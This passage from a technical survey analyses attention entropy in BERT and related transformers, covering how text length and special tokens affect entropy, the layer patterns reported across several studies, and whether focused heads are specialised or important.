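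Researchers can also leave out special tokens in several ways. Dropping the rows of [CLS] and [SEP] changes little in a long text. Dropping their columns without rescaling, as Voita and colleagues do with the end-of-sentence token, lowers the peak weight wherever a special token had the largest weight. Dropping the columns and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 can turn a very focused row into a nearly even one, because only the small weights on words remain. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) rescales in this way, keeping only the patches of an image. The rescaled entropy measures how a head divides its attention within the content, but not how much attention the content receives. Whether the choice matters depends on the measure. When Clark and colleagues took the most attended word as a head's prediction, they ignored [SEP] and [CLS], and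 reported that this made no significant difference to accuracy for most heads.

### Why longer texts raise entropy

The maximum entropy, $\ln n$, grows with the text. But there is a second effect, which concerns how the softmax divides its weight. Let the scores in a row lie between $m$ and $M$. In the softmax formula the numerator is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$, so every weight satisfies

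$$\alpha_j \le \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

If the range of the scores stays the same, doubling the length of the text halves this limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove this and the matching lower limit, $e^{-(M-m)}/n$, in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, and call the effect dispersion. They also prove that the range stays bounded in a transformer whose input vectors come from a finite set. Each attention step takes weighted averages of vectors, which stay within the region that the vectors span. The feed-forward blocks are continuous functions, so they map a closed and bounded region to another one. The scores therefore have a fixed range that doesn't depend on $n$, and in a long enough text every weight in every head falls below any given positive threshold. The proof covers both encoders and decoders.

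The limit of infinite length is not very relevant to BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens, but the inequality already matters at ordinary lengths. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 2B, a small decoder from Google, and found that the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.69 across heads. With that gap, no token among 4,000 can receive more than 7.4% of the attention. But the gaps ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, and at the upper end the inequality doesn't limit how much attention one token can receive.

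Take a head in which one token scores 5 above all the others, which are equal. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5+n-1)$. The head's preference is the same at every length, but both measures change a great deal:

| Text length | Peak weight | Entropy (nats) | Entropy divided by ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.54 | 2.92 | 0.60 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 5.37 | 0.86 |

Text length can change the shape of a layer curve as well as its height, because heads respond to length differently. For example, a model might have three successive layers that differ in how sharply they attend. In the first, all heads attend evenly. In the second, one token scores 5 above the rest, and in the third, one token scores 10 above the rest.

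| Layer | Entropy at 32 tokens | Entropy at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, even attention | 3.47 | 6.24 |
| 2, one token 5 ahead | 1.05 | 5.37 |
| 3, one token 10 ahead | 0.02 | 0.25 |

The big drop in attention entropy comes between layers 1 and 2 on short texts and between layers 2 and 3 on long texts. Two researchers testing the same model on texts of different lengths would therefore place the start of focused attention in different layers.

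Attention in trained heads can spread out as the input gets longer. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with a single head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the right item at that size, but its weights became more even as they repeatedly doubled the set. In the first layer of Gemma 2B, entropy also rose when they lengthened a list of numbers in the prompt.

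*Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) plots entropy against position for every head of a decoder after adjusting the scale of each head's scores for texts of 8,000 tokens. Most heads keep a constant entropy at all positions, while the lower layers stay close to the maximum. So dispersion is not inevitable over the lengths people use, provided a head's scores can spread far enough apart to offset it.

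*Addressing the Length Bias Problem in Document-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2023) derives, by an approximation, that entropy stays steady if the scores grow in proportion to $\ln n$. In the example above, this increases the scores too much. Going from 32 to 512 tokens multiplies $\ln n$ by 1.8, which raises the top token's lead from 5 to 9 and lowers the entropy from 1.05 to 0.60 nats. The rule is therefore only a rough guide to how much the scores must grow.

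### Corrections for length

The most common correction is to divide entropy by $\ln n$. This usefully fixes the maximum at 1, but the result can still grow with length. In the last column of the first table, it rises from 0.30 to 0.86 for a head whose preference never changes. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* therefore makes too strong a claim when it says that the division makes entropy interpretable whatever the number of image patches, as does *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* when it says that the division removes the mechanical growth of entropy with context length.

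Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that, for softmax with bounded scores, normalised entropy (entropy divided by $\ln n$) tends to 1 as the text grows. This follows from the lower limit on entropy in *LM-Infinite*, $\ln n - 2B$, where $B$ is the bound on the scores. Dividing that limit by $\ln n$ gives $1 - 2B/\ln n$, which tends to 1 because $B$ stays fixed. Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with a function that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero, so normalised entropy can stay below 1 as long as the number of tokens with nonzero weight grows slowly enough.

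One could subtract entropy from $\ln n$ instead of dividing by $\ln n$. This works well for a head whose scores look like independent draws from one distribution, because the difference then settles at a constant as the text gets longer. It fails in the example with one favoured token, where the difference drops from 2.41 nats at 32 tokens to 0.87 at 512. No formula that uses only $H$ and $n$ will work for both heads.

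The top-$k$ and fixed-window versions of entropy in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* both rescale the weights they keep to sum to 1. In the favoured-token case with $k = 32$, the top-$k$ version gives 1.05 nats at every length in the table, which removes the length effect completely. But at 512 tokens the 32 largest weights hold only 27% of the attention, so the measurement leaves out the other 73%. The correction would also be less exact if the other tokens had unequal scores, because a longer text has more high-scoring tokens to choose from. The fixed-window result depends on where the favoured token is. With a window of 32 positions, the entropy is again 1.05 nats when the token is inside the window, but 3.47, the maximum, when it is outside.

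The paper compares normalised entropy with raw entropy computed in three ways: over all response tokens, over only the first 512, and keeping only the 256 largest weights. Under all four measures, low-entropy tokens need fewer positions than high-entropy tokens to collect a given share of their attention. This is reassuring but expected, since entropy measures nearly the same thing. The findings about distance reverse with the normalisation, so probably no conclusion should be drawn from them. With normalised entropy, low-entropy tokens attend slightly farther away. With raw entropy, high-entropy tokens do, partly because tokens late in a response have more context, which gives them both higher entropy and more distant tokens to attend to.

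The paper avoids comparing responses of different lengths by ranking tokens only against others in the same response. Context still grows within a response, so the researchers also trained models on only the first 20% or only the last 20% of the response tokens. Neither reproduced the results of selecting tokens by entropy, which is decent evidence that the entropy groups reflect more than position.

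### The length of the training texts

The length of the training texts also affects entropy, and no formula applied afterwards can remove this effect because it changes the model itself. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained decoders with 1.2 billion parameters on texts of different maximum lengths, from 256 to 8,192 tokens, and measured average entropy at several fixed test lengths. At every test length, the models trained on longer texts had lower entropy. By contrast, entropy rises when a fixed model receives a longer text. The result fits the idea that training on long texts pushes attention scores apart, which counteracts dispersion.

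It is not certain that training length caused the drop in entropy. Muhtar and colleagues gave every model the same amount of computation, so the model trained at a length of 8,192 tokens took only 1/32 as many training steps as the one trained at 256, and entropy might depend on the number of steps. Entropy did not simply follow model quality, though. As training length increased, entropy kept falling, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.5 at the shortest length to 14.5 at 2,048 tokens and then rose to 16.3 at 8,192.

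They also report the share of weights below 0.001, which is less informative. In a text of 8,192 tokens, a head that attends equally to every token gives each one a weight of about 0.00012, so it would count as completely sparse.

The models are decoders, and the effect may differ in size in encoders. But encoders with the same architecture are also trained on texts of different lengths. He and colleagues note that the original BERT saw shorter texts for the first 90% of its training steps, whereas they trained their BERT models on 512 tokens throughout. This alone could cause a difference in entropy between the original and theirs.

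### What to compare a curve with

The first baseline for a layer curve is an untrained model. Clark and colleagues used a BERT with pre-trained word and position vectors and random weights everywhere else, but only to judge how much grammar a parser could recover from attention, not to measure entropy. Muhtar and colleagues initialize their weights randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a layer with BERT-base's dimensions, that gives the scores in a row a variance $v$ of roughly 0.09. By the approximation $H \approx \ln n - v/2$, the entropy is then only about 0.05 nats below the maximum. An untrained BERT should therefore have a nearly flat curve close to $\ln n$, and nearly all of the shape in a trained BERT's curve comes from training.

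This is not true of ModernBERT, because of its 128-token windows. On a 512-token text, entropy can't exceed 4.85 nats in the windowed layers but can reach 6.24 in the others, so even an untrained model would have a zigzag curve.

Shuffling the words in a text tests whether sentence structure explains a layer's entropy, because it destroys the grammar but keeps the length, vocabulary and special tokens. If the entropy hardly changes, the researcher has no grounds for attributing its level to sentence structure. A large change is weaker evidence that structure matters, because BERT rarely sees scrambled text in training and might be reacting to the unfamiliar input. A pattern that survives shuffling isn't necessarily trivial, since a head that attends to the previous token would do so in either case.

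Matching text lengths is easy and would prevent many of the errors above. Researchers can cut all texts to the same number of tokens, or draw a separate curve for each of several lengths, which also shows whether the shape depends on length. Models with different vocabularies divide the same passage into different numbers of tokens, so comparisons between models need particular care. Length can also distort comparisons between token types if one type is more common in short texts, as question marks may well be.

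A curve should also show spread, but spread across heads means something different from spread across texts. Veličković and colleagues draw one line per head, with the mean and standard deviation across heads on top. Those heads are all the heads in the layer, 12 in the case of BERT, so their standard deviation describes how much they differ and is not a margin of error. The margin of error comes from the choice of texts. Rows from the same text resemble each other, so a researcher should estimate it by resampling whole texts. Treating 1.5 million rows as independent would make almost any difference between two layers look significant. Neither kind of spread shows whether a second training run of the same architecture would give a different curve, and measuring that requires training the model again.

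## Layer patterns reported in BERT and other encoders

Most accounts of BERT's layer patterns come from a study by Clark and colleagues, who gave BERT-base pairs of consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs, formatted as in pre-training but without masked words. For each of the 144 heads, they measured how much attention goes to neighbouring tokens and to special tokens and punctuation, and how broad the attention is. Later studies repeated parts of this on other texts, on fine-tuned models and on a second encoder, and found much of the same pattern. The clearest exception is a BERT trained on program code.

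### Where each layer sends its attention

Most heads give little attention to the query token itself, but a few attend mainly to its neighbours. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, in layers 1, 2 (two heads), 3 and 6, give more than half to the next token. Six of these nine heads are in the first four layers. All nine must have an average maximum weight above 0.5, so their average entropy is below 3.12 nats for texts of up to 128 tokens.

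Heads in the early layers attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the last layers to periods and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. When [SEP] is the query token, over 90% of its attention goes to itself and the other [SEP].

Clark and colleagues did not report peak weights, but the attention shares for [SEP] set limits on both peak weight and entropy. In layers 6 to 10, where the two [SEP] tokens receive over half of all attention, the average peak weight is at least 0.25 and the average entropy at most 3.46 nats. The limits are much tighter for attention from [SEP] itself, which places 90% of its weight on two tokens. Its average peak weight is at least 0.45 and its average entropy at most 1.43 nats. A separate entropy curve for [SEP] would therefore be low in any layer where this holds, regardless of the entropy for other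 tokens.

Attention to punctuation affects entropy differently from attention to [SEP], because a text contains many more periods and commas than [SEP] tokens. A hypothetical head that divides 60% of its attention evenly between two [SEP] tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the other 126 tokens has an entropy of 3.02 nats and a peak weight of 0.30. If the 60% goes evenly to 12 punctuation marks instead, the entropy is 4.07 nats and the peak weight is 0.05. Entropy could therefore rise by about one nat towards the last layers just because attention moves from [SEP] to punctuation. The rise would be smaller if each token attended mainly to one nearby comma.

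The shift in attention from [CLS] in earlier layers to [SEP] in later ones replicates well. Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned uncased BERT-base on seven language tasks and found the shift in every task. They also looked for heads in which nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or negations attract attention from the whole text. Some heads did attend more to nouns, direct objects or negations after fine-tuning, but these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP].

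Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, studied attention sinks in BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder with 24 layers and its own start and end markers. Attention sinks are tokens that, whatever they mean, attract large weights from most other tokens. In both models, the heads counted as specialised all attend to the start marker in early layers and the end marker in later layers. This result covers only a minority of the heads in XLM-RoBERTa-large, where 77 of 384 count as specialised.

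There is less evidence for the final shift, from [SEP] to punctuation. Kovaleva and colleagues did not measure attention to punctuation, and the short sentences that Ruscio and colleagues used contain little punctuation.

### How concentrated the attention is

Clark and colleagues found the broadest heads in the first layer. These heads typically give no word more than 10% of their attention. But another head in that layer gives over half of its attention to the next token, so an average over the layer mixes two very different kinds of head. Such mixtures don't seem typical. When Clark and colleagues compared all pairs of heads by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their attention weights, heads in the same layer were often fairly similar.

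In most layers, the entropy of attention from [CLS] is close to the entropy for all tokens. In the last layer, however, [CLS] attends very broadly, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats. Clark and colleagues connect this with next-sentence prediction, which requires [CLS] to gather information from the whole input.

Ruscio and colleagues provide figures for both encoders, measured on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens about mathematics, chemistry, medicine and physics:

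| Model | "Max attention", first layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 2.32 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.20 |

The paper never defines "max attention", and it is probably not the average peak weight. There are at least three things it could mean:

- **The largest weight in any head.** This is very unlikely, because BERT's first layer contains a head that gives more than half of its attention to the next token. The largest weight in that layer should therefore be well above 0.34.
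- **The average peak weight.** This is possible but would be odd. In texts of at most 50 tokens, an average peak weight of 0.88 limits the entropy of the middle layer to 0.85 nats. The same calculation gives at most 1.21 nats for the last layer and 3.22 for the first. For the mean over all 12 layers to reach 2.32, the other nine would have to average about 2.5 nats. The middle layer would then be an isolated dip, whereas Clark and colleagues found attention concentrated on [SEP] all the way from layer 6 to layer 10.
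- **The largest entry after averaging the heads' matrices.** This fits best. A single sentence has only one [SEP], and if [SEP] gives about 90% of its attention to itself, that entry alone would be close to 0.9 in the middle layers.

If the third reading is right, 0.88 comes from a single row of the matrix and is very little evidence of how a typical word attends. Whichever reading is right, these figures are not directly comparable with the head confidence that Voita and colleagues measured in translation models.

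The layer labels are also unreliable. The paper labels the three BERT values as layers 0, 6 and 12, but a 12-layer model counted from 0 ends at layer 11, which the paper elsewhere calls BERT's final layer. The labels for XLM-RoBERTa-large (0, 11 and 23) do fit a 24-layer model. The 12 is probably a mistake for 11, so the table above describes the layers as first, middle and last.

The mean entropies are easier to interpret, although the paper doesn't specify whether it averages the heads before computing them. An entropy of 2.32 nats corresponds to about 10 effective tokens. Comparing this with 3.89 nats doesn't show that BERT generally attends more narrowly than [CLS] does in the last layer. For a 50-token sentence, the maximum is 3.91 nats, so 3.89 would mean almost even attention.

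Other measurements in the same paper also suggest that attention becomes more concentrated from the first layer to the middle. In XLM-RoBERTa-large, the standard deviation of the attention weights is 0.020 in the first layer, peaks at 0.095 in layer 12 and drops to 0.060 in the last. Entropy falls by 1.02 nats between the first and last layers. The share of attention on sinks, which Ruscio and colleagues identify with a percentile threshold, starts at about 30% in both models. In BERT it is highest in the last layer, at 77%. In XLM-RoBERTa-large it reaches 85% in layer 21 but is 44% in the last layer.

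At least for encoders, these results contradict the claim in *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* that attention is more focused in early layers than in late ones. Attention is broadest in the first layer of both models by most of these measures. The pattern in the last layer is less clear and may well depend on the model.

### After fine-tuning

To see which layers fine-tuning changes most, Kovaleva and colleagues flattened each head's attention matrix into a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the vectors from before and after fine-tuning. The last two layers changed most for six of the seven tasks. The exception was a task about pairs of questions from Quora.

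A pre-trained model's curve is therefore more likely to hold for a fine-tuned model in the first ten layers than in the last two. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how concentrated attention is. If fine-tuning makes a head move 0.9 of its attention from one token to another, the similarity drops close to zero while entropy and maximum weight stay the same. A high similarity is more informative, because two nearly identical attention matrices must also have nearly the same entropy.

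Kovaleva and colleagues also sorted the fine-tuned models' attention matrices by appearance into vertical stripes (attention to a few fixed tokens), diagonals (attention to neighbours), a mixture of stripes and diagonals, blocks (attention within one of two sentences), and varied patterns that fit none of these. They labelled about 400 matrices by hand, then trained an image classifier to label the rest. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on the hand-labelled set.

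The heterogeneous class ranged from 32% of matrices for a paraphrase task to 61% for the Quora task. The rest had one of the simple shapes, but not all of these are focused. A stripe or a diagonal requires large weights on particular tokens, but a block can be very broad if the tokens of a sentence attend evenly to each other.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) measured entropy after fine-tuning, on tasks without ordinary language. In the main task, ListOps, the model evaluates nested operations on digits. For example, the answer to [MAX 2 3 [MIN 1 5 6 1 2] 1 [FIRST 1 4 2] 8] is 8. BERT-base reached 95.1% accuracy on a version with easy operations like these.

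Entropy was lowest mostly in layers 6 to 11, and attention in the last layer was broad. Layer 6 had the lowest entropy for both of the short sequences plotted, and layers 6, 10 and 11 were among the lowest for a longer one. In the attention plots, numbers in layer 6 tend to attend to the operator of their own sub-list, while in layer 10 the answers to the sub-lists receive the most attention.

This evidence for a layer curve is weak because it comes from three sequences. The experiment also can't show that learning ListOps caused the dip, because it has no entropy curve for BERT before fine-tuning. The low stretch nearly coincides with layers 6 to 10, where [SEP] dominates attention in the pre-trained model, so the fine-tuned model may have kept this pattern. However, Ballout and colleagues hid the special tokens in their attention plots and rescaled the remaining weights. If they did the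 same for entropy, which is unclear from the paper, attention to [SEP] can't directly explain the dip.

### BERT trained on program code

All the models so far began with pre-training on human language. In *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT*, Sharma and Fard (2022) trained a BERT-base from scratch on Java code without comments, using BERT's two original pre-training tasks. The model learned both tasks well, recovering 87% of masked tokens and getting about 95% of next-sentence predictions right.

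Its attention to special tokens was very low, with averages for individual heads ranging from 0 to 0.10, compared with 0 to 0.6 in the English model. [SEP] received more attention than [CLS] in every layer, so there was no early stage dominated by [CLS]. Attention to [SEP] rose between layers 4 and 6 and then declined until layer 10, which was closer to the English model's timing.

Some of the difference in level may come from the calculation. Sharma and Fard divide the attention to a special token by its number of occurrences, so a text with two [SEP] tokens would get half the score that a simple total would give. But doubling 0.10 gives 0.20, still far below 0.6. The amount of training may matter more. The Java model was trained on about 165,000 records in four days on a single graphics processor, far less training than the original BERT had, and heavy attention to special tokens might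 take longer to develop.

Identifiers (the names of variables, methods and classes) received 30% to 45% of the attention up to layer 11. In the last layer, separators such as semicolons, commas and brackets received the most. Similarly, the last layers of the English model attend to periods and commas. The results for code are not corrected for chance. Identifiers and separators are the most frequent tokens in code, as Sharma and Fard note, so they would receive the most attention even if it were spread evenly across tokens.

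Attention to neighbours was also similar to English. The tokens immediately to the left and right received about 30% of the attention on average, with little change between layers. So BERT's architecture and training tasks don't guarantee large weights on special tokens, though they seem to favour attention to nearby tokens. One model trained once isn't enough to tell whether code itself or the shorter training explains the difference in attention to special tokens.

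### Attention by syntactic role

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, 2026) divides words by their role in the sentence, whereas layer curves for token types usually put nearly all words in one group, with special tokens and punctuation in two others. Liu and Wu ran the pre-trained, uncased BERT-base on 800 sentences from British and American fiction, 200 for each of four sentence patterns, including the resultative ("She painted the wall red") and the way construction ("He fought his way to the top").

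For each head, they added up the attention that the subject, verb or object receives from all other tokens in the sentence. They then measured how well this total separates each pair of sentence patterns, using the Fisher discriminant ratio:

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the mean totals for the two patterns, and $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are their variances. For example, if objects receive an average total of 1.0 in one pattern and 1.4 in another, with a variance of 0.04 in each, the ratio is 2.

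The object had the highest ratios in almost all layers, peaking in layers 4 to 7. The verb came second and followed a similar curve, while the subject and [CLS] had low ratios throughout. A high ratio means that the amount of attention a word receives differs reliably between sentence patterns, not that the amount is large. The study doesn't report entropy or maximum attention weight, so the peak in layers 4 to 7 is not evidence that attention is more focused there.

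It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from syntax. The object in the way construction is always the word "way", and three of the six comparisons involve this construction. A head that responds unusually to this one word would raise the object's average ratio even if it were not sensitive to objects in general. Repeating the analysis with only the other three patterns would be a simple check.

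The object stands out in some of the same layers where [SEP] starts to dominate. Both can happen because one measure compares sentences and the other compares tokens within a text. A head can give most of its attention to [SEP] in all 800 sentences and still divide the small remainder among verbs and objects differently from one sentence to the next.

### Newer encoders and decoders

None of these studies covers ModernBERT or another encoder released since 2024, and the patterns may not carry over. ModernBERT's 128-token windows cap entropy in most layers, but this matters only for longer texts, not for sentences of up to 50 tokens like those Ruscio and colleagues used, so a useful measurement would need both short and long texts. ModernBERT is also trained without next-sentence prediction, so it would be a good test of whether that task causes the broad attention from [CLS] in BERT's last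 layer.

Ruscio and colleagues report mean entropies of 2.20 and 2.32 nats for the two encoders, and between 0.69 (Pythia-12B) and 1.54 (Qwen2.5-3B) for their 13 decoders. A large part of the gap could arise because each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which caps the entropy of the $i$-th token's attention at $\ln i$. In a text of 50 tokens, these caps average 2.97 nats, compared with 3.91 for an encoder.

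As a rough correction, if every text had 50 tokens, the encoders' means would be 56% and 59% of the maximum, and the decoders' means would be between 23% and 52%. The decoders' means would still be lower, but the decoder with the broadest attention would come close to the encoders. The models also differ in size, training data and vocabulary, so the remaining difference isn't necessarily caused by the restriction on attention.

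In the two decoders for which the paper tests the change, entropy falls between the first and last layers, as it does in XLM-RoBERTa-large. The drop is 0.41 nats in Llama-3.2-3B and 2.11 nats in Qwen2.5-7B. The restriction can't explain these drops, because it is the same in every layer of a model.

In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid the changing limit by measuring only the final token, which can attend to the whole text even in a decoder. They divide its entropy by $\ln n$. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small decoder, the heads with consistently low entropy across 11 tasks mostly showed attention-sink behaviour, much like the BERT heads that concentrate on [SEP]. However, the final token's attention may not represent that of the other tokens.

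Chen and colleagues also trained a decoder with 573 million parameters from scratch and found that its entropy generally fell during training. The differences between heads grew quickly and then shrank in the deep layers, but grew steadily in the shallow layers. If encoders develop similarly, the shape of a layer curve depends partly on how long the model has trained, which would make comparisons such as the one between English and Java harder to interpret.

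The table lists the measurements together. Only some of them concern entropy or peak weight.

| Study | Model | Data | Measure | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | 1,000 Wikipedia segments, up to 128 tokens | Attention by position and token type | Neighbours mostly in early layers; [CLS] early, [SEP] in the middle, punctuation late |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT-base | Same | Entropy | Broadest heads in layer 1; 3.89 nats from [CLS] in the last layer |
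| Ruscio and colleagues | BERT-base | Wikipedia sentences, 6 to 50 tokens | "Max attention" (undefined), entropy | 0.34, 0.88 and 0.81 in first, middle and last layers; mean entropy 2.32 nats |
| Ruscio and colleagues | XLM-RoBERTa-large | Same | Same | 0.17, 0.47 and 0.35; mean entropy 2.20 nats |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Seven language tasks | Cosine similarity to pre-trained attention | Last two layers change most in six tasks |
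| Ballout and colleagues | BERT-base, fine-tuned | Three ListOps sequences | Entropy | Lowest mostly in layers 6 to 11; broad last layer |
| Sharma and Fard | BERT-base trained on Java | Java code | Attention by token type | At most 0.10 on special tokens; identifiers lead until layer 11, then separators |
| Liu and Wu | BERT-base | 800 sentences from fiction | Difference between sentence patterns in attention received | Largest for the object, with a peak in layers 4 to 7 |
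| Ruscio and colleagues | 13 decoders | Wikipedia sentences, 6 to 50 tokens | Entropy | Means of 0.69 to 1.54 nats, partly because of restricted attention |
| Chen and colleagues | Decoder with 573 million parameters | Successive stages of training | Normalised entropy of the final token | Falls during training; heads in deep layers diverge first |

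## Whether focused heads are specialised or important

Researchers often treat a focused head as an important one. For example, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) keeps the heads with the lowest entropy in a language model and sets the output of the rest to zero, on the grounds that focused attention suggests "greater information content". This inference holds only if a focused head selects particular tokens, the selection serves a definite function, and the model needs that function. A head can select particular tokens without serving a definite function, or serve a function that the model does not need.

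### Whether low entropy means selection

When a row has low entropy, a few tokens hold most of the weight, but not necessarily because of their content. Many focused heads in BERT attend to a neighbouring token or to [SEP], and the low-entropy heads that Chen and colleagues found in Qwen3-0.6B mostly attend to sinks. A simple check is to replace the words of a text while keeping its length and markers. If the largest weight stays in the same place whatever the words are, its location depends on position or markers.

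A head's average entropy can also come mostly from rows in which the head isn't performing its function. In BERT's head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. If 5 tokens in 100 are direct objects, the other 95 determine nearly all of the average, so it could stay almost the same even if direct objects stopped attending to their verbs.

### Heads with an identifiable function

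Voita and colleagues looked for heads with definite functions in the encoders of translation models, which have 6 layers of 8 heads and translate from English into Russian, German or French. They call a head positional if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice the previous or next token. These heads are also strongly focused. In all three language pairs, every positional head has an average peak weight above 0.8. For a sentence of 24 tokens, the average length in one of their datasets, the head's average entropy is therefore at most 1.13 nats.

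The evidence on grammar, by contrast, doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Voita and colleagues measured how often a head's largest weight, excluding the end-of-sentence token, falls on a word in a given grammatical relation to the query token. Their baseline was always to choose the most common relative position for that relation. In an English-Russian model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, the best head finds a verb's direct object 78% of the time (baseline 41%) but its subject only 45% of the time (baseline 35%). In a model trained on subtitles, the best head finds the subject 77% of the time (baseline 45%) and the object 61% of the time (baseline 46%). Voita and colleagues suggest that subtitles require more attention to subjects because the subjects vary more between first, second and third person.

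Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, using newspaper sentences annotated for grammar. They treated the word that receives the most attention as the head's prediction and compared this with always choosing the word at a fixed distance. The table gives the best head for some of the relations they tested. In each of the specific relations, the dependent word attends to the word it depends on. For example, a determiner such as "the" attends to its noun.

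| Relation | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Fixed-distance baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Passive auxiliary | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Verb particle | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Compound noun | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The results for direct objects and determiners are impressive, since BERT was not trained to identify grammatical relations. But no single head identifies them well overall. The best one is right for 34.5% of all relations, only 8.2 points above the baseline. For compound nouns, the best of 144 heads beats the baseline by 0.2 points, which is no evidence of specialisation.

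These accuracies depend on where the peak falls, not on its height. Suppose that in a text of 128 tokens, a head puts 0.02 of each direct object's attention on its verb and spreads the rest evenly over the other tokens. Its accuracy would be 100%, although its entropy for these objects would be 4.845 nats, against a maximum of 4.852. Clark and colleagues don't report how much weight their syntactic heads put on the predicted word. Some of these heads may be focused, but the accuracies can't show that low entropy indicates a grammatical function, or that high entropy rules one out.

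The same method finds a head for coreference, the task of linking expressions that refer to the same person or thing. Head 5-4 picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 27% for choosing the nearest mention and 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word. That is good for a component with no training on the task, but not better than a simple system of hand-written rules, which reaches 69%.

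To find out how much grammar all the heads contain together, Clark and colleagues trained a small parser on their attention weights. For each word $j$, the parser estimates the probability that $j$ depends on word $i$:

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^{k}_{ji}\Big)$$

Here $\alpha^{k}_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $k$, and the parser learns only two numbers per head, $w_k$ and $u_k$. It attaches 61% of words correctly, not much better than the 58% of a small network without BERT that uses only the distance between two words and their GloVe vectors, an older kind of word representation. But a second version, which uses the GloVe vectors to decide how much to rely on each head for each pair of words, reaches 77%. When BERT's layers have random weights, this version reaches only 30%, so most of its success comes from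 what BERT learned in training.

The heads together therefore provide much more grammatical information than the best single head. The parser also uses every weight, including small ones, so some of this information may lie in parts of the row that the peak weight doesn't measure.

### Whether the model needs focused heads

Voita and colleagues expected confident heads, those with a high average peak weight, to be important for translation. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the model's top-ranked next word and works backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. A head's relevance is the sum of its neurons' relevance, rescaled within its layer and averaged over a development set, so it only allows comparisons between heads in the same layer.

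In each layer, a few heads are much more relevant than the others, and these tend to be the confident ones. Voita and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonable but give no correlation. They plot confidence for only one model, trained on English-Russian subtitles. Most positional heads are among the most confident and the most relevant.

The most relevant head in the first layer is a clear exception. Its average peak weight is low, but it has a definite function, which is to point to rare words. In the subtitles model, among sentences with a token outside the 500 most common, its largest weight falls on the rarest token 66% of the time and on one of the two rarest 83% of the time. A head with the same function is the most relevant in the first layer of every model they trained. A threshold on peak weight would miss it. Its entropy is less certain, because the peak weight measure excludes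 the end-of-sentence token.

Relevance is an estimate, so Voita and colleagues also pruned heads. They multiplied the output of each encoder head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$\text{loss} = \text{translation loss} + \lambda \sum_{h} \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The gates are random during training, and the sum is the expected number of heads still in use. A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for keeping a head. By the end of training, almost every gate is either fully open or fully closed, so the heads with closed gates can be removed. The decoder's parameters stay fixed, which prevents the decoder from compensating for the removed encoder heads.

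On the WMT data, removing 38 of the English-Russian model's 48 encoder heads lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, from about 29.6. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. On subtitles, the model lost 0.25 BLEU with only 4 heads left. The specialised heads were the last to be removed. With 17 heads left, the subtitles model still had every function that Voita and colleagues had identified, including attention to rare words.

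This is good evidence that the heads' functions matter, but weaker evidence that their focus does. The surviving heads include some with the rare-word function, and Voita and colleagues sort them by function rather than by confidence. Functions also move between heads during pruning, so a surviving head may have a function it did not have in the original model. For example, some positional heads start to track grammatical relations when few heads remain.

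Heads that can be removed after training still seem to help a model learn. Voita and colleagues pruned encoder and decoder heads together, then trained models from scratch with the same small set of heads. The models trained from scratch scored up to 0.5 BLEU lower than the pruned ones.

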